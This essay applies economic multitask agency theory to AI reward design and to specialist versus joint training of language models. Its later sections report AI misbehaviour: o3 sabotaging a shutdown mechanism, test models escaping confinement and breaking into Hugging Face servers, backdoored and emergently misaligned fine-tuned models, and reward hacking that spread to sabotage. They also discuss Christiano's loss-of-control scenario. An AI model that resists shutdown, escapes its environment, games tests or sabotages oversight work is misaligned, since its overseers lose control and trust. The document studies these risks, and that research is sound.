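Dividing work can also cause losses that the 1991 model leaves out. In *The "Pupil" Factory*, Fryer (2018) used a randomized trial at 46 public elementary schools in Houston, Texas, to measure the overall effect of dividing work among teachers. The title refers to Adam Smith's pin factory, where dividing the work into separate steps greatly increased output.

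From the 2013–14 school year, teachers in the treatment schools specialized in a subset of mathematics, science, social studies and reading. Principals used test results, classroom observations or recommendations to decide which subjects each teacher taught relatively best. Earlier estimates by Condie, Lefgren and Sims had suggested that matching teachers to their best subjects could raise achievement by up to 0.08 standard deviations a year (a standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores vary).

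Instead, over two years, pupils in the treatment group scored 0.11 standard deviations a year lower than the comparison group on an index that added their mathematics and reading results from high-stakes tests. This is a little over 0.05 in each subject, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. The loss was almost the same on low-stakes tests, at 0.10. It was 0.12 in the first year and 0.09 in the second, a difference small enough to be chance, so there is little sign that the schools were only having trouble adjusting.

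Scores on the high-stakes tests fell by 0.30 for pupils in special education, compared with 0.10 for other pupils. Pupils in the treatment group also missed about a third of a day more school each year and had 13% more serious behavioural incidents.

Fryer argues that specialized teachers knew their pupils less well. On average, teachers in the treatment group taught 26% fewer subjects but 23% more pupils, and they were less likely to report adapting lessons to individual children. The larger losses in special education fit this explanation. But pupils may also have lost time moving between classrooms, and teachers may have found it harder to enforce rules consistently. The trial measures the combined effect of these changes, and Fryer says he cannot separate them.

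Losing familiarity may have done more harm than the scores show, because the estimate includes any benefit from giving teachers their best subjects, which would have offset part of the loss. Some teachers in the comparison group already specialized and some in the treatment group did not, so the figures measure the effect of encouraging schools to specialize, not of a complete switch.

The Houston schools split jobs by subject, not by how easy the work was to measure. Tests covered both mathematics and reading, and the trial added no new bonus for either, so the benefit that Holmström and Milgrom expected from stronger incentives in separate jobs could not arise. The trial is evidence about the harm from splitting a job where it helps to know the same children all day. It does not show whether the benefits of sorting tasks by measurability would outweigh that harm.

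### Testing the sorting rule itself

Experiments therefore provide good evidence of effort distortion, at least when managers cannot see the neglected work. The evidence that measurement affects job boundaries is correlational, though the trucking study is much more informative than a simple comparison of firms. Sorting tasks into jobs by how easily an employer can measure them has hardly been tested.

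Testing is difficult partly because a test has to change both the jobs and the pay. In the earlier example, two workers ran machines and also cleaned and oiled them. The daily value of their work, minus the cost of any extra effort, was as follows.

| Division of work | Fixed wages | Commission on machine output |
|---|---|---|
| Both workers do both tasks | $24 | $20 |
| Each worker does one task | $24 | $26, with the cleaner still on a fixed wage |

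The employer benefits only by both splitting the jobs and adding a commission. An experiment that only split the jobs would find no benefit, and one that only added a commission would find a loss. Neither field study tested the combination, since the Fujian researchers changed workers' pay but not their tasks and the Houston schools did the reverse with teachers.

A proper test would randomly assign workers to all four combinations and secretly measure the unrewarded task, as the Fujian inspectors did. It would also need tasks that can be divided between people, such as maintenance and machine operation. In schools, the closest equivalent is Derek Neal's plan to have some teachers specialize in soft skills. If that plan reduced familiarity as much as in Houston, the stronger incentive would first have to make up for a loss of about 0.05 standard deviations a year in each subject.

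## What carries over from workers to trained AI systems

Unlike the workers in these studies, who get tired, need money and dislike losing it, a trained model draws no salary and doesn't tire. Anyone who wants to use the 1991 results to argue for narrow AI roles therefore has to find an AI counterpart for each part of the economic model and check which results still hold where the match is poor.

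### Rewards as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares AI rewards to contracts with gaps. No contract covers every circumstance, because people can't foresee them all, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify everything that matters. Rewards have gaps for similar reasons. Designers overlook side effects, better rewards take more engineering work, and for some goals nobody knows how to build a reward that a system can learn from.

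One of their examples is a robot rewarded for moving boxes across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will knock it over, since the reward covers only boxes. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase even though her contract doesn't mention it. She could lose money, her reputation or her peace of mind by breaking it, so law and custom fill the gap in the contract.

They also apply the 1991 argument directly. Fetching coffee is really two tasks, fetching the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room, though a designer may think of it as one. In a self-driving car, speed is easy to reward and consideration for other drivers is hard, so the designer may have to reward speed less strongly than is technically possible. But they warn that the parts of a task may not be modular, meaning a designer can't improve them separately. This limits what narrow roles can achieve,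 as it does in factories.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), which treats a language model as the agent in a formal contract problem, calls this earlier work "mostly a conceptual framework". Comparing AI systems to workers explains why rewards have gaps, but it doesn't establish which results about jobs apply to AI.

### Matching the parts

| In the 1991 model | Closest counterpart in AI | Quality of the match |
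|---|---|---|
| Commission rate | Weight of a task's score in the training reward | Good during training, but usually absent once the model is in use |
| Effort | Computation per answer, training time or model capacity | Fair, though nothing gets tired |
| Fixed wage | No reward for the task, with behaviour left to pretraining and instructions | Fair, if the model already behaves usefully |
| Forbidden activities | Withheld tools and permissions | Good, and software can enforce partial limits too |
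| Dislike of risk | None evident | Poor |
| Separate workers | Models with separate weights | Good for separate weights, poor for copies |

Increasing the reward for a behaviour during training makes it more common, much as a higher commission does. But a salesperson keeps earning commission on the job, while developers often freeze a model's parameters before releasing it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* points out that such a system is not explicitly pursuing any reward when people use it. Any effort distortion is then left over from training, and a new reward can't correct it until the developer trains the model again.

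A worker's effort is harder to match to something in an AI system. The developer decides how much training time each task gets, so training time isn't hidden from the developer the way a worker's effort can be hidden from an employer. A model's capacity, which depends on how many weights it has, limits what it can learn, but the model doesn't choose how to divide that capacity among tasks. The closest match is the computation used for each answer. A model with room for 2,000 words of reasoning can use them to get a program to pass its tests or to make the program easy to maintain.

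The developer can record all of that working, which is more than an employer knows about a teacher's day, but the record is harder to interpret. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes how neural networks work as still largely mysterious. It also suggests that developers can design rewards to prevent shirking, since AI agents have no inherent dislike of work. That would remove idleness but not misdirected effort, such as that of the help desk technician who works hard but closes unsolved tickets.

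In the 1991 model, tasks compete because of how the work feels to the person doing it, while in AI they compete because one output can't have every good quality at once. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) likens substitutes and complements in a worker's effort to constraints that link the features of an AI system's output. For example, a brief answer can't also cover every exception. Unlike an employer, who can't lengthen the day, a developer can relax some of these limits by allowing longer answers.

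A fixed wage makes sense only if the worker does something useful without a bonus. A pretrained model often meets that condition, because it has learned from human writing how to explain an answer or lay out a program clearly. The developer can rely on pretraining and instructions for those qualities, but a strong reward for something else may erode them.

One way to limit this is to penalize the model for moving too far from its pretrained behaviour. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* represents the trade-off as maximizing

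λ × average reward − distance from the starting behaviour

where λ is the strength of the optimization. The best compromise multiplies the starting probability of each behaviour by *e*^(λ × its score) and then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose a pretrained model writes a sound program 40% of the time, a broken one 59% of the time, and one that exploits a flaw in the tests 1% of the time. Broken programs score 0 and exploits score 1. Sound programs score 0.8, because they fail a few badly written tests. With λ at 5, sound programs rise to 91% of the total and exploits to 6%. With λ at 30, exploits rise to 91% and sound programs fall to 9%.

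*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves a general result it calls Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, some reward applied with limited strength will improve on the starting behaviour, however little information the designer can give about the true goal. The case for moderate incentives therefore has a fairly close counterpart in AI training.

Withholding a tool from an AI system closely resembles forbidding an employee an activity, with two differences. First, the employer in the 1991 model can't limit how much of an activity the employee does, but software can set such limits, for instance by allowing an AI agent ten web searches or letting it read a file but not change it. Second, an AI system, unlike an employee, doesn't accept lower pay in return for more freedom, so the developer only has to compare a tool's usefulness with the harm it might do.

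These limits work only if the AI agent can't alter the software that enforces them. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down.

### An agent with no dislike of risk

Ordinary reward training optimizes for the average score, so a method that scores 0 half the time and 1 the other half counts the same as one that always scores 0.5. Nothing in this training corresponds to a worker who wants extra pay for an uncertain income.

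Language models can still express attitudes to risk. Hadfield and Koh report experiments in which models chose between gambles much as textbook economic agents would. They also report later work that questions whether such preferences are stable. But when a model advises a customer against a gamble, that is not evidence that the model is averse to variation in its own training score.

If risk aversion, *r*, is zero, the savings in Propositions 5 to 7 disappear, because they consist entirely of lower compensation for risk. In the earlier example of noisy and exact tasks, an employer who followed the sorting rule would then lose a little, because the effort cost is 0.257 with unequal jobs and 0.250 with equal ones.

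The argument for forbidding side activities weakens too. Under Proposition 4, the best commission equals the full value of the main work when *r* is zero, so the employer has no reason to forbid anything, however noisy the measure. Restrictions help only if the employer keeps the commission low for another reason, such as protecting work that nobody can measure.

Taken alone, indifference to risk favours a broad job. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that if the agent doesn't mind risk and has enough money, the principal can in effect sell it the project. The agent pays a lump sum and keeps all the returns, so it has every reason to make the best decisions. The AI equivalent is a system rewarded for everything its owner values. They suggest, for example, that a system for tagging photographs on a social network might also be rewarded according to the network's size, its advertising revenue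 and any bad publicity. If such a reward were complete, incentives would give no reason to divide the work.

The case for narrow AI roles must therefore rest on the neglect of what the reward leaves out. Proposition 1 still holds because its proof doesn't depend on risk. The gain from separate jobs in the machine example also still holds. Wang and Huang also find neglect in a model of AI with a fixed effort budget and no noise or risk aversion.

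Balmaceda's 2011 model suits AI better than the sorting rule does, because its firm splits jobs to keep workers from chasing an imperfect score rather than to reduce what it pays them for bearing risk. The minimum payment the firm guarantees each extra worker resembles the fixed cost of building and running another AI model.

### Noise as a training cost

A defender of the sorting rule could reply that noise hinders AI training too, because training compares attempts and random errors in the scores make good attempts harder to recognize. If a method's scores vary from one attempt to the next with a variance of 1, and an unreliable grader adds errors with a variance of 3, the developer needs four times as many attempts to estimate the method's average score with the same precision. The number of extra attempts grows in proportion to the noise variance, just as the charge for risk does.

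But the sorting rule doesn't carry over, because it works by putting noisy tasks where the commission is low. Halving a commission cuts the compensation a worker needs for risk to a quarter, but a developer who halves a reward weight needs as many attempts as before, since the errors and the real differences between attempts shrink by the same proportion. The rule against sharing tasks doesn't carry over either, because a developer can pool the attempts of two copies of a model. The developer also pays for the extra attempts only once, during training, whereas an employee wants compensation for risk every month.

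Noise is a reason to keep scores separate. If a developer adds a grader's erratic opinion of a program's style to its exact test result, the total shows less reliably which methods pass the tests. The developer can solve this without building two models, by recording the two scores separately or asking for several opinions. Unit tests have almost no noise, so the argument from noise is weakest for the checkable tasks that supporters of narrow AI roles have in mind.

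### Rewards that cover only part of the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied neglect in a model without noise or risk aversion. A person values *L* attributes of the world, but the robot's reward covers only *J* of them, where *J* < *L*. Raising any attribute uses up part of a shared limit, which leaves less room to raise the others. The robot keeps improving its score until it is as close to the maximum as it can get.

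Their first theorem states that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the reward will be at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it and use the resources this frees to raise an attribute in the reward.

The harm depends on how low that level is. Suppose the world has two attributes, *a* and *b*, with a total value of

−2^(−*a*) − 2^(−*b*)

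and a shared limit of *a* + *b* ≤ 0. One more point of either attribute halves the harm that comes from lacking it. The world starts at *a* = −2 and *b* = 2, with a value of −4.25, and the reward covers only *a*. If *b* can't fall below 0, the robot raises *a* to 0 and the value improves to −2. If *b* can fall to −3, the value drops to about −8. If *b* can fall to −10, it drops to about −1,024.

The second theorem generalizes this. For any level of harm, if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any fixed, incomplete reward will eventually do at least that much harm. The theorem requires *compactness*, which loosely means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse. Without compactness, some incomplete reward can avoid this harm.

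Less extreme cases can go well for a while. In one of their examples, the owner of a content recommendation system values four things equally: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four quantities can sum to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 and the other two at about 6.8, for a total of 17.6. If the reward covers only revenue and engagement, the total can rise to 20, when all four equal 5. It then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being drop to zero.

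Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a version of their model in which the robot cannot alter the omitted attributes. In that version, a suitable reward makes every gain in the score a real gain. This is the best formal support in their paper for narrow roles, because a system that can only read invoices has few ways to damage anything else. But a designer would have to protect many attributes, including some that nobody has thought of.

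A person can also revise the reward at regular intervals. If the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough, rewarding whichever attributes matter most at the time guarantees improvement. In the content example, revenue and engagement matter most at first. Once all four attributes reach 5, they matter equally and the guarantee ends, which is where the owner should stop. Regular revision doesn't help against a robot that would destroy something valuable for a negligible gain in its score, and the person should switch off such a robot at once. Combining regular revision with protection for the omitted attributes eventually leads to the best possible state, given some further assumptions about the shapes of the value and the limit.

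The theorems support the claim about neglect more strongly than any claim about dividing work, because they concern one robot and don't compare a single broad system with several narrow ones. The robot also has no useful habits of its own and optimizes without restraint, unlike a pretrained model that a developer deliberately keeps near its starting behaviour. Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to cause unlimited harm, though milder neglect remains likely.

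### The dispute between Hanson and Christiano

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has described a future in which machine learning makes easily measured goals much easier to pursue than others. A system can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants. In this future, companies would raise profits by manipulating customers, and law enforcement would reduce complaints while giving people a false sense of security. Christiano also feared that influence-seeking systems would spread because they do well on whatever standard people apply, until humans lost control.

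In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that research on principals and agents doesn't support such an extreme outcome. Agents can earn *agency rents*, extra gains they get because others can't see everything they know and do. Hanson expects these rents, and the principal's losses, to grow roughly in line with the value of the work. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, yet they typically find only modest rents and failures. He argues, for example, that a twelve-year-old monarch isn't obviously worse off with cleverer advisers.

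He lists hidden actions, noisy results and risk aversion among the things that make agency harder. A trained model has no evident aversion to risk, so AI could be an easier case than human employment in that respect. Hidden actions remain a problem, and so does any part of the goal that the reward omits.

This research probably can't settle the dispute, because most models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. The homeowner can't measure the contractor's care but knows that he may neglect it. An AI accident may instead come from an action that nobody considered, and a model that excludes such actions can't show that they are rare. An economist can add them, but only by assuming what the principal overlooks, and the result then follows almost directly from that assumption.

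The models also rarely give the agent better judgement than the principal, and most assume that someone can enforce the contract. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems could do harm even if they earned only ordinary rents, by building up influence over many years and using it later, outside the relationship that the model describes.

Small changes in the assumptions can also reverse the conclusions. In research on job design, for example, whether one worker should do two tasks can depend on whether that worker can pay a fine. Hanson's defenders can fairly answer that every theory simplifies, and that critics should name the assumption that matters. For narrow AI roles, an obvious candidate is the assumption that different workers have separate minds.

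### Copies that share one set of weights

A factory can pay its machine operator a bonus for output without changing the colleague who cleans and oils the machines. Two copies of an AI model, however, have the same weights. If a developer trains the model with a reward for output and uses it in both jobs, the maintenance copy will have the same learned habits as the operator copy, even if the developer gives them different instructions and tools.

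In the machine example, a small amount of this would cancel the benefit. Separate jobs were worth only $2 a day more than fixed wages for both workers, and $16 of their daily value came from care for the machines. If rewarding one copy for output reduced the value of the other copy's care by more than an eighth, or $2 a day, separate jobs would be worth less than fixed wages.

Training on one task can also improve performance on another, as when practice in mathematics improved a small model's science scores. But the effects can be harmful too. Hadfield and Koh describe a model that advised a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin after researchers fine-tuned it to write insecure code. The original model did not do this. The training used examples of bad code, so the result doesn't show what training with rewards would do. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey,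 concludes that reward hacking also generalizes widely, because a model can learn to treat the evaluator as something separate from the task. Experiments are needed to determine how often this happens and how far it spreads.

Copies of a model also violate the 1991 assumption that errors in different measures are unrelated. Five hundred clerks will misread an invoice in different ways, but copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Hadfield and Koh warn that such shared mistakes don't average out.

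Separate specialist models are more like separate employees, because rewarding one leaves the other unchanged, even if both started from the same pretrained weights. The separation ends if the developer later trains a single model to reproduce what both can do, as DeepSeek did with its experts. Giving a shared generalist a narrow role can still limit the damage it can do, because it has fewer tools. But the narrow role doesn't protect the unrewarded work from the effects of the reward, and that protection was the reason for giving the two jobs to different people.

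## Training AI on tasks whose results can be checked

Under the 1991 theory, an employer may benefit from putting easily measured work into a separate job and rewarding it strongly. AI developers already reward checkable work strongly, and several train a separate model on each kind. They explain why in their technical reports, and their reasons mostly differ from Holmström and Milgrom's. Researchers have also run experiments to test whether a reward for one task has effects outside that task.

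### One training cycle

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA trained small reasoning models on mathematics. Each cycle starts with a batch of 128 problems whose answers are known. The model writes eight attempts at each problem, showing its working and putting the final answer in a marked box. A program compares the boxed answer with the known one and gives the attempt a score of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If the working switches to a different language from the question, the attempt scores −1.

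The training algorithm then compares attempts at the same problem by subtracting the group's average score from each attempt's score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make each fragment of text in the right attempts slightly more likely and each fragment in the wrong ones slightly less likely. The process then repeats with the next batch. Each stage of the mathematics training took between 100 and 200 such steps.

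If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, each gets zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. NVIDIA therefore drops most problems that the model always or never solves.

Apart from the language penalty, the score depends only on the boxed answer, but the training update applies to the whole attempt. Muddled working that reaches the right number is therefore reinforced as much as clear working. Like the essays in the teacher's job, clarity isn't rewarded directly, so what happens to it depends on whether clear working helps the model reach right answers or gets in the way.

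### What makes a task checkable

Mathematics suits this method because many problems have a single short answer that a program can check. Code takes longer to check because a computer has to run it, but no person has to judge the result. For general helpfulness, Wang and colleagues used a *reward model*, a second model trained on 82,000 pairs of better and worse answers to predict which answer people would prefer.

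Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA removed proofs from their mathematics training data because they are difficult to verify, and multiple-choice questions because a model can easily guess the answers. Developers can still reward proofs, but doing so takes more work. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an experimental model that DeepSeek trained with a reward method developed for proofs.

Some tasks are hard to do but easy to check. *DeepSeek-V3.2* gives the example of planning a three-day trip from Hangzhou. The traveller doesn't want to repeat any city, hotel, attraction or restaurant, and the budget for meals on the second day depends on the price of the hotel. Finding a plan that meets all the conditions takes a long search, but a short program can check a finished plan. DeepSeek generated 4,417 tasks of this kind, each with a checking program.

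The traveller presumably also wants to enjoy the trip, and a plan full of dull museums could meet every condition. Advice is hard to reward because its quality depends not only on the conditions a customer lists, which a program can check, but also on things the customer didn't mention and on how events turn out. Essays have no answer key either, since two good essays on the same question may have almost no sentences in common.

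A developer can check some features of an essay, such as its length, but rewarding a model for those features can make its essays worse. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model only for obeying checkable instructions, it did worse on a test that approximates human preferences. A badly written summary could still earn full marks if it kept to the word limit.

One of their remedies was to combine two scores. An answer that broke the instructions scored 0, while one that followed them scored 1 plus the reward model's rating, a number between 0 and 1. After this stage, a reasoning model with 8 billion weights had gained 37.8 points on a test of following instructions and lost 3.6 on the test of human preferences. The firm in Holmström's example does something similar when it pays for noisy customer feedback as well as for sales.

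A program that enforces a word limit can count words perfectly and still reward a bad summary. This is a counterexample to *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), which describes verifiable rewards as eliminating reward hacking.

### Specialists, stages and mixtures

DeepSeek built *DeepSeek-V3.2* by first training specialist models in six domains, including mathematics, programming and web search, as well as for writing and general questions. These specialists produced training examples for a single model. DeepSeek then trained that model by reinforcement learning on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in one stage to avoid *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses earlier skills as it learns new ones. Rule-based checks scored the reasoning and agent tasks, and an AI grader scored the general tasks.

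For *DeepSeek-V4*, the company replaced this mixed stage with *on-policy distillation* from more than ten specialists. The model being trained, called the student, writes its own answer to a prompt. The specialist for that subject then supplies the probability it would have given to each fragment of the answer. In a simple version of the method, the signal for each fragment is

log(specialist's probability / student's probability).

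If the student gave a word a probability of 20% and the specialist would have given it 60%, the signal is about +1.1, and training makes the word more likely. If the specialist would have given it only 5%, the signal is about −1.4. DeepSeek used a version that needs more computation because it compares the probabilities of every possible next fragment. It chose distillation because mixed reinforcement learning and merging weights directly often reduce performance.

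*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, gives a similar reason: a "see-saw" effect in which improving one skill makes others worse. Distillation from specialists has become common. *Motif 3* (2026) describes using seven specialists, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using twelve. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) also objects to training on one domain after another because the result may depend on the order.

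Wang and colleagues trained on one domain after another, starting with human preferences and moving on to following instructions, mathematics, programming and software repair. They did this partly to save time, because checking mathematics is orders of magnitude faster than checking code, and in a mixed run the fast checks would have to wait for the slow ones. They also kept mathematics and competitive programming out of the preference stage because the reward model might judge them less reliably than the exact checks used later. In an early experiment, including mathematics in that stage lowered the score on a competition test by 2%.

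This is the closest any of these developers comes to the 1991 sorting rule. The order of training also depended on how good the measures were. In the first version, preference training cut scores for following instructions by 12 to 21 points, so NVIDIA trained on instructions afterwards. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) puts instruction training first, because preference training with a different kind of reward model barely affected those scores. A better measure may have removed much of the conflict between the two tasks, although NVIDIA also changed other parts of the training.

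*Nemotron-Cascade 2* also combines multiple-choice science questions, tool use and structured output in a single training stage. These tasks didn't interfere with each other and took similar amounts of time to answer and check. Some skills still declined as the number of tasks grew, so NVIDIA added a round of distillation from the best earlier versions of the model.

NVIDIA came to a different conclusion with another series of models. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), training on all tasks at once was more stable than training in stages, gave better results overall and was less prone to reward hacking. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports stable gains from training in 21 environments together, where an environment is a set of tasks with its own tools and checks. Training in only one environment severely lowered scores on other tests. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) also uses a single stage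 for tasks as different as mathematics, office work and safety. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) adds training on human preferences to the same stage, and each example goes to its own checker or reward model.

Developers therefore sort training mainly by subject. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that specialists in mathematics, coding and other domains learn from different kinds of feedback, so sorting by subject partly sorts by measurability too. But developers usually separate subjects because of interference, forgetting and the time that checks take, not to protect work that nobody can measure. They also end up with one set of weights for all the tasks, so the separation lasts for only part of the training.

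An AI developer has less need than a school to separate subjects. A teacher with a bonus for arithmetic can move time from essays to arithmetic, but a model in training cannot answer a mathematics problem instead of an essay question, because the developer chooses the prompts. The developer can also reward each prompt differently within a single run. Training on one subject can still worsen performance on another because they share the same weights, and qualities of the same answer, such as accuracy and clarity, might still compete. Separate training runs for mathematics and essays would not prevent that competition.

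### Comparisons with joint training

*To Mix or To Merge* compared joint and separate training on five domains, using a model with 4 billion weights. Training five specialists and distilling them into one model took about 17,230 hours of processor time. Training one model on all five domains together took about 10,050 hours, 58% as much. The distilled model averaged 61.6 on nine tests and the jointly trained one 61.2. With the specialists' training cut so that both approaches used similar amounts of processor time, the jointly trained model scored 4.15 points higher.

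The experiment found little interference between domains, and mathematics, coding and science improved one another. But mixed training severely weakened the model's ability to verify how it reached an answer. A developer who looked only at the average scores would have missed this loss.

*Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* adds a third approach, which combines the specialists' weights directly. It sums the changes that training made to each specialist's weights, scales the total down and adds it to the original model's weights. This takes only minutes once the specialists exist. The table gives some of the scores for the smaller of two models.

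| Test | Original model | Specialist in that domain | Combined weights | Mixed run | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (2026) | 53.1 | 58.4 | 61.6 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| Following unfamiliar instructions | 30.3 | 49.0 | 41.0 | 39.8 | 47.3 |
| Using software tools | 63.9 | 72.2 | 71.8 | 71.3 | 72.4 |
| Average of eight tests | 57.0 | 63.9 | 63.7 | 62.3 | 63.3 |

The three approaches differ by at most 1.4 points on average, but by much more on some tests. On instruction following, the mixed run kept about half of the specialist's gain, while distillation kept about nine tenths. In mathematics, the mixed run did better than distillation. With the larger model, the mixed run scored 45.7 on a 2025 competition test, compared with 39.2 for the specialist and 37.1 for the distilled model.

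Training on mathematics, science and code together improves results in all three. Instruction following and tool use have little in common with the other domains, and in a mixed run each improves in proportion to its share of the prompts. Instruction-following prompts made up 19% of the mixture, so a developer seeking better results on them could try a larger share before paying for a specialist model.

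Distillation also limits how good the student can get, since it learns to imitate its teachers and gets no reward for surpassing them. None of the three approaches lowered scores on two skills left out of training, factual recall and reasoning over long texts. This is mildly reassuring about the neglect of untrained skills, but both skills are easy to test, so the result is little evidence about tact or good judgement.

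In Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, the distilled model's losses don't follow measurability in any simple way. The model matched or slightly exceeded its best teachers in competition mathematics and programming, while its score for creative writing, which is harder to check, fell from 90.1 to 86.2. That drop resembles the neglect that the 1991 model predicts. But the distilled model's score on difficult chat prompts, which also have no answer key, rose from 50.0 to 54.1, and its largest shortfall, 6.3 points below the best teacher, was on a web search test whose questions have definite answers.

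### Exact checks of the wrong thing

An automatic check can be consistent and still be wrong. To create training tasks in software repair, DeepSeek collected bug reports from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, along with the change that fixed each bug. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that DeepSeek accepted a task only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass without making any passing test fail.

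This condition shows only that one correct solution passes the tests. Other correct solutions might still fail, and some wrong ones might pass.

In 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 software repair problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. It examined problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests. The rate for the whole set is probably lower, since faulty tests are one reason models fail, but it would be about 16% even if every other problem were sound. OpenAI also estimated that about 30% of the tasks in a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, are broken.

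These are tests for finished models, so the figures don't measure the quality of any developer's training tasks. But developers build many training tasks in much the same way. A faulty test produces a misleading score in either setting, but it does more damage in training because it also affects what the model learns. As with the help desk's count of closed tickets, repeating the measurement doesn't correct the error.

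Cheating makes a model hard to measure even after training. The research organization METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts that involved cheating. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the two higher figures should not be taken literally. Still, the highest is more than 20 times the lowest, and more attempts would not settle which one to use, because that depends on what someone decides to count as doing the task.

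In July 2026, OpenAI reported an incident that occurred while it was testing whether its models could exploit software flaws. For the test, it had reduced the models' usual refusals to help with hacking. The models had a narrow task and were supposed to be confined to an isolated environment, but they escaped, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and reached the benchmark's solutions. Grading only the final solutions would not have penalized the models for any of this.

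### How far the effects of narrow training spread

A model uses the same weights for all its tasks, so training it on one task normally affects how it does others, and many of these effects are useful. Xiaomi found that training on coding tasks also improved mathematics and general reasoning. It is harder to tell whether a model that learns to behave badly in one task will also behave badly in others.

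Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, ran the insecure code experiment that Hadfield and Koh describe. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a set of questions chosen because they brought out the effect, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The 20% figure is therefore not an estimate for ordinary use.

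In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as flawed, but the harmful answers almost disappeared, so flawed code alone doesn't explain them. The model seems to have learned something more general from the original examples, in which the assistant deceived its users.

In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. It then gave harmful answers to other questions mainly when the trigger was present. The trigger limited the bad behaviour to some extent, but would also have hidden it from anyone who tested the model without the phrase.

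This training used written examples rather than rewards. Anthropic studied rewards directly in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments chosen from Anthropic's production training because they were known to be open to these cheats. One cheat was to end the program early with a signal that made the tests appear to have passed.

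The model learned to cheat, and it also began to behave worse in tests unrelated to the reward. For example, when the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts, although its training had never rewarded sabotage.

Anthropic then tested several remedies. After standard safety training on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved in some agent tasks. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the model from cheating. Anthropic also tried *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated almost all the time, but misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%.

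Inoculation prompting did not stop the cheating, but it prevented most of the spread of bad behaviour beyond the original task, so that spread depends on more than the reward. The context in which the model learned the behaviour made a large difference, as it did in the control experiment with insecure code. A developer may therefore be able to contain the effects of a narrow reward without training a separate model. But the developer has to know in advance that the model might cheat, and the model still cheats on the original task.

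The Anthropic experiment shows what can happen after a model learns to cheat, but not how often models learn to cheat in ordinary training. The researchers supplied the cheats and chose environments where they would work. A developer who fixed those environments would have removed the cheating, from which the model's other behaviour seems to have spread.

These results suggest that narrowing a task does not by itself contain the effects of training on it. Giving a specialist its own weights keeps those effects out of other models, but distillation may pass them on, because the student imitates its teachers' behaviour. For *Motif 3*, the developers turned off the automatic checks during distillation, so nothing in that stage directly rewarded correct answers. If a specialist had learned to exploit its tests, the student could learn the exploit along with the specialist's real skills.

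Narrow training lets a developer inspect a few checks more thoroughly than the checks for 21 environments. But NVIDIA found that training on many tasks at once made reward hacking less likely. The quality of the check probably matters more than the number of tasks. If a company strongly rewards a model for passing tests as faulty as those OpenAI audited, and then uses the same weights to answer customers, the damage may not be limited to the code.

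## Checking the parts and checking the whole

Suppose a company uses two narrow AI systems to pay its bills. One reads each invoice and reports the amount due, and the other sends the money. A supplier posts an invoice and also emails a copy. The first system reads both correctly, the second sends exactly the amounts it receives, and the company pays twice. Each system would pass even a perfect check of its own work. The case for narrow roles therefore depends partly on how many errors like this arise from combining the systems, and on whether it is practical to look for them.

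### Drexler's bounded services

In 2019, AI safety researchers worried mainly about a single, very capable AI agent pursuing its goals over the long term. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed a different path to advanced AI, called comprehensive AI services. Many systems would each provide a particular service, and together they would eventually cover every task people want to automate, including developing new services.

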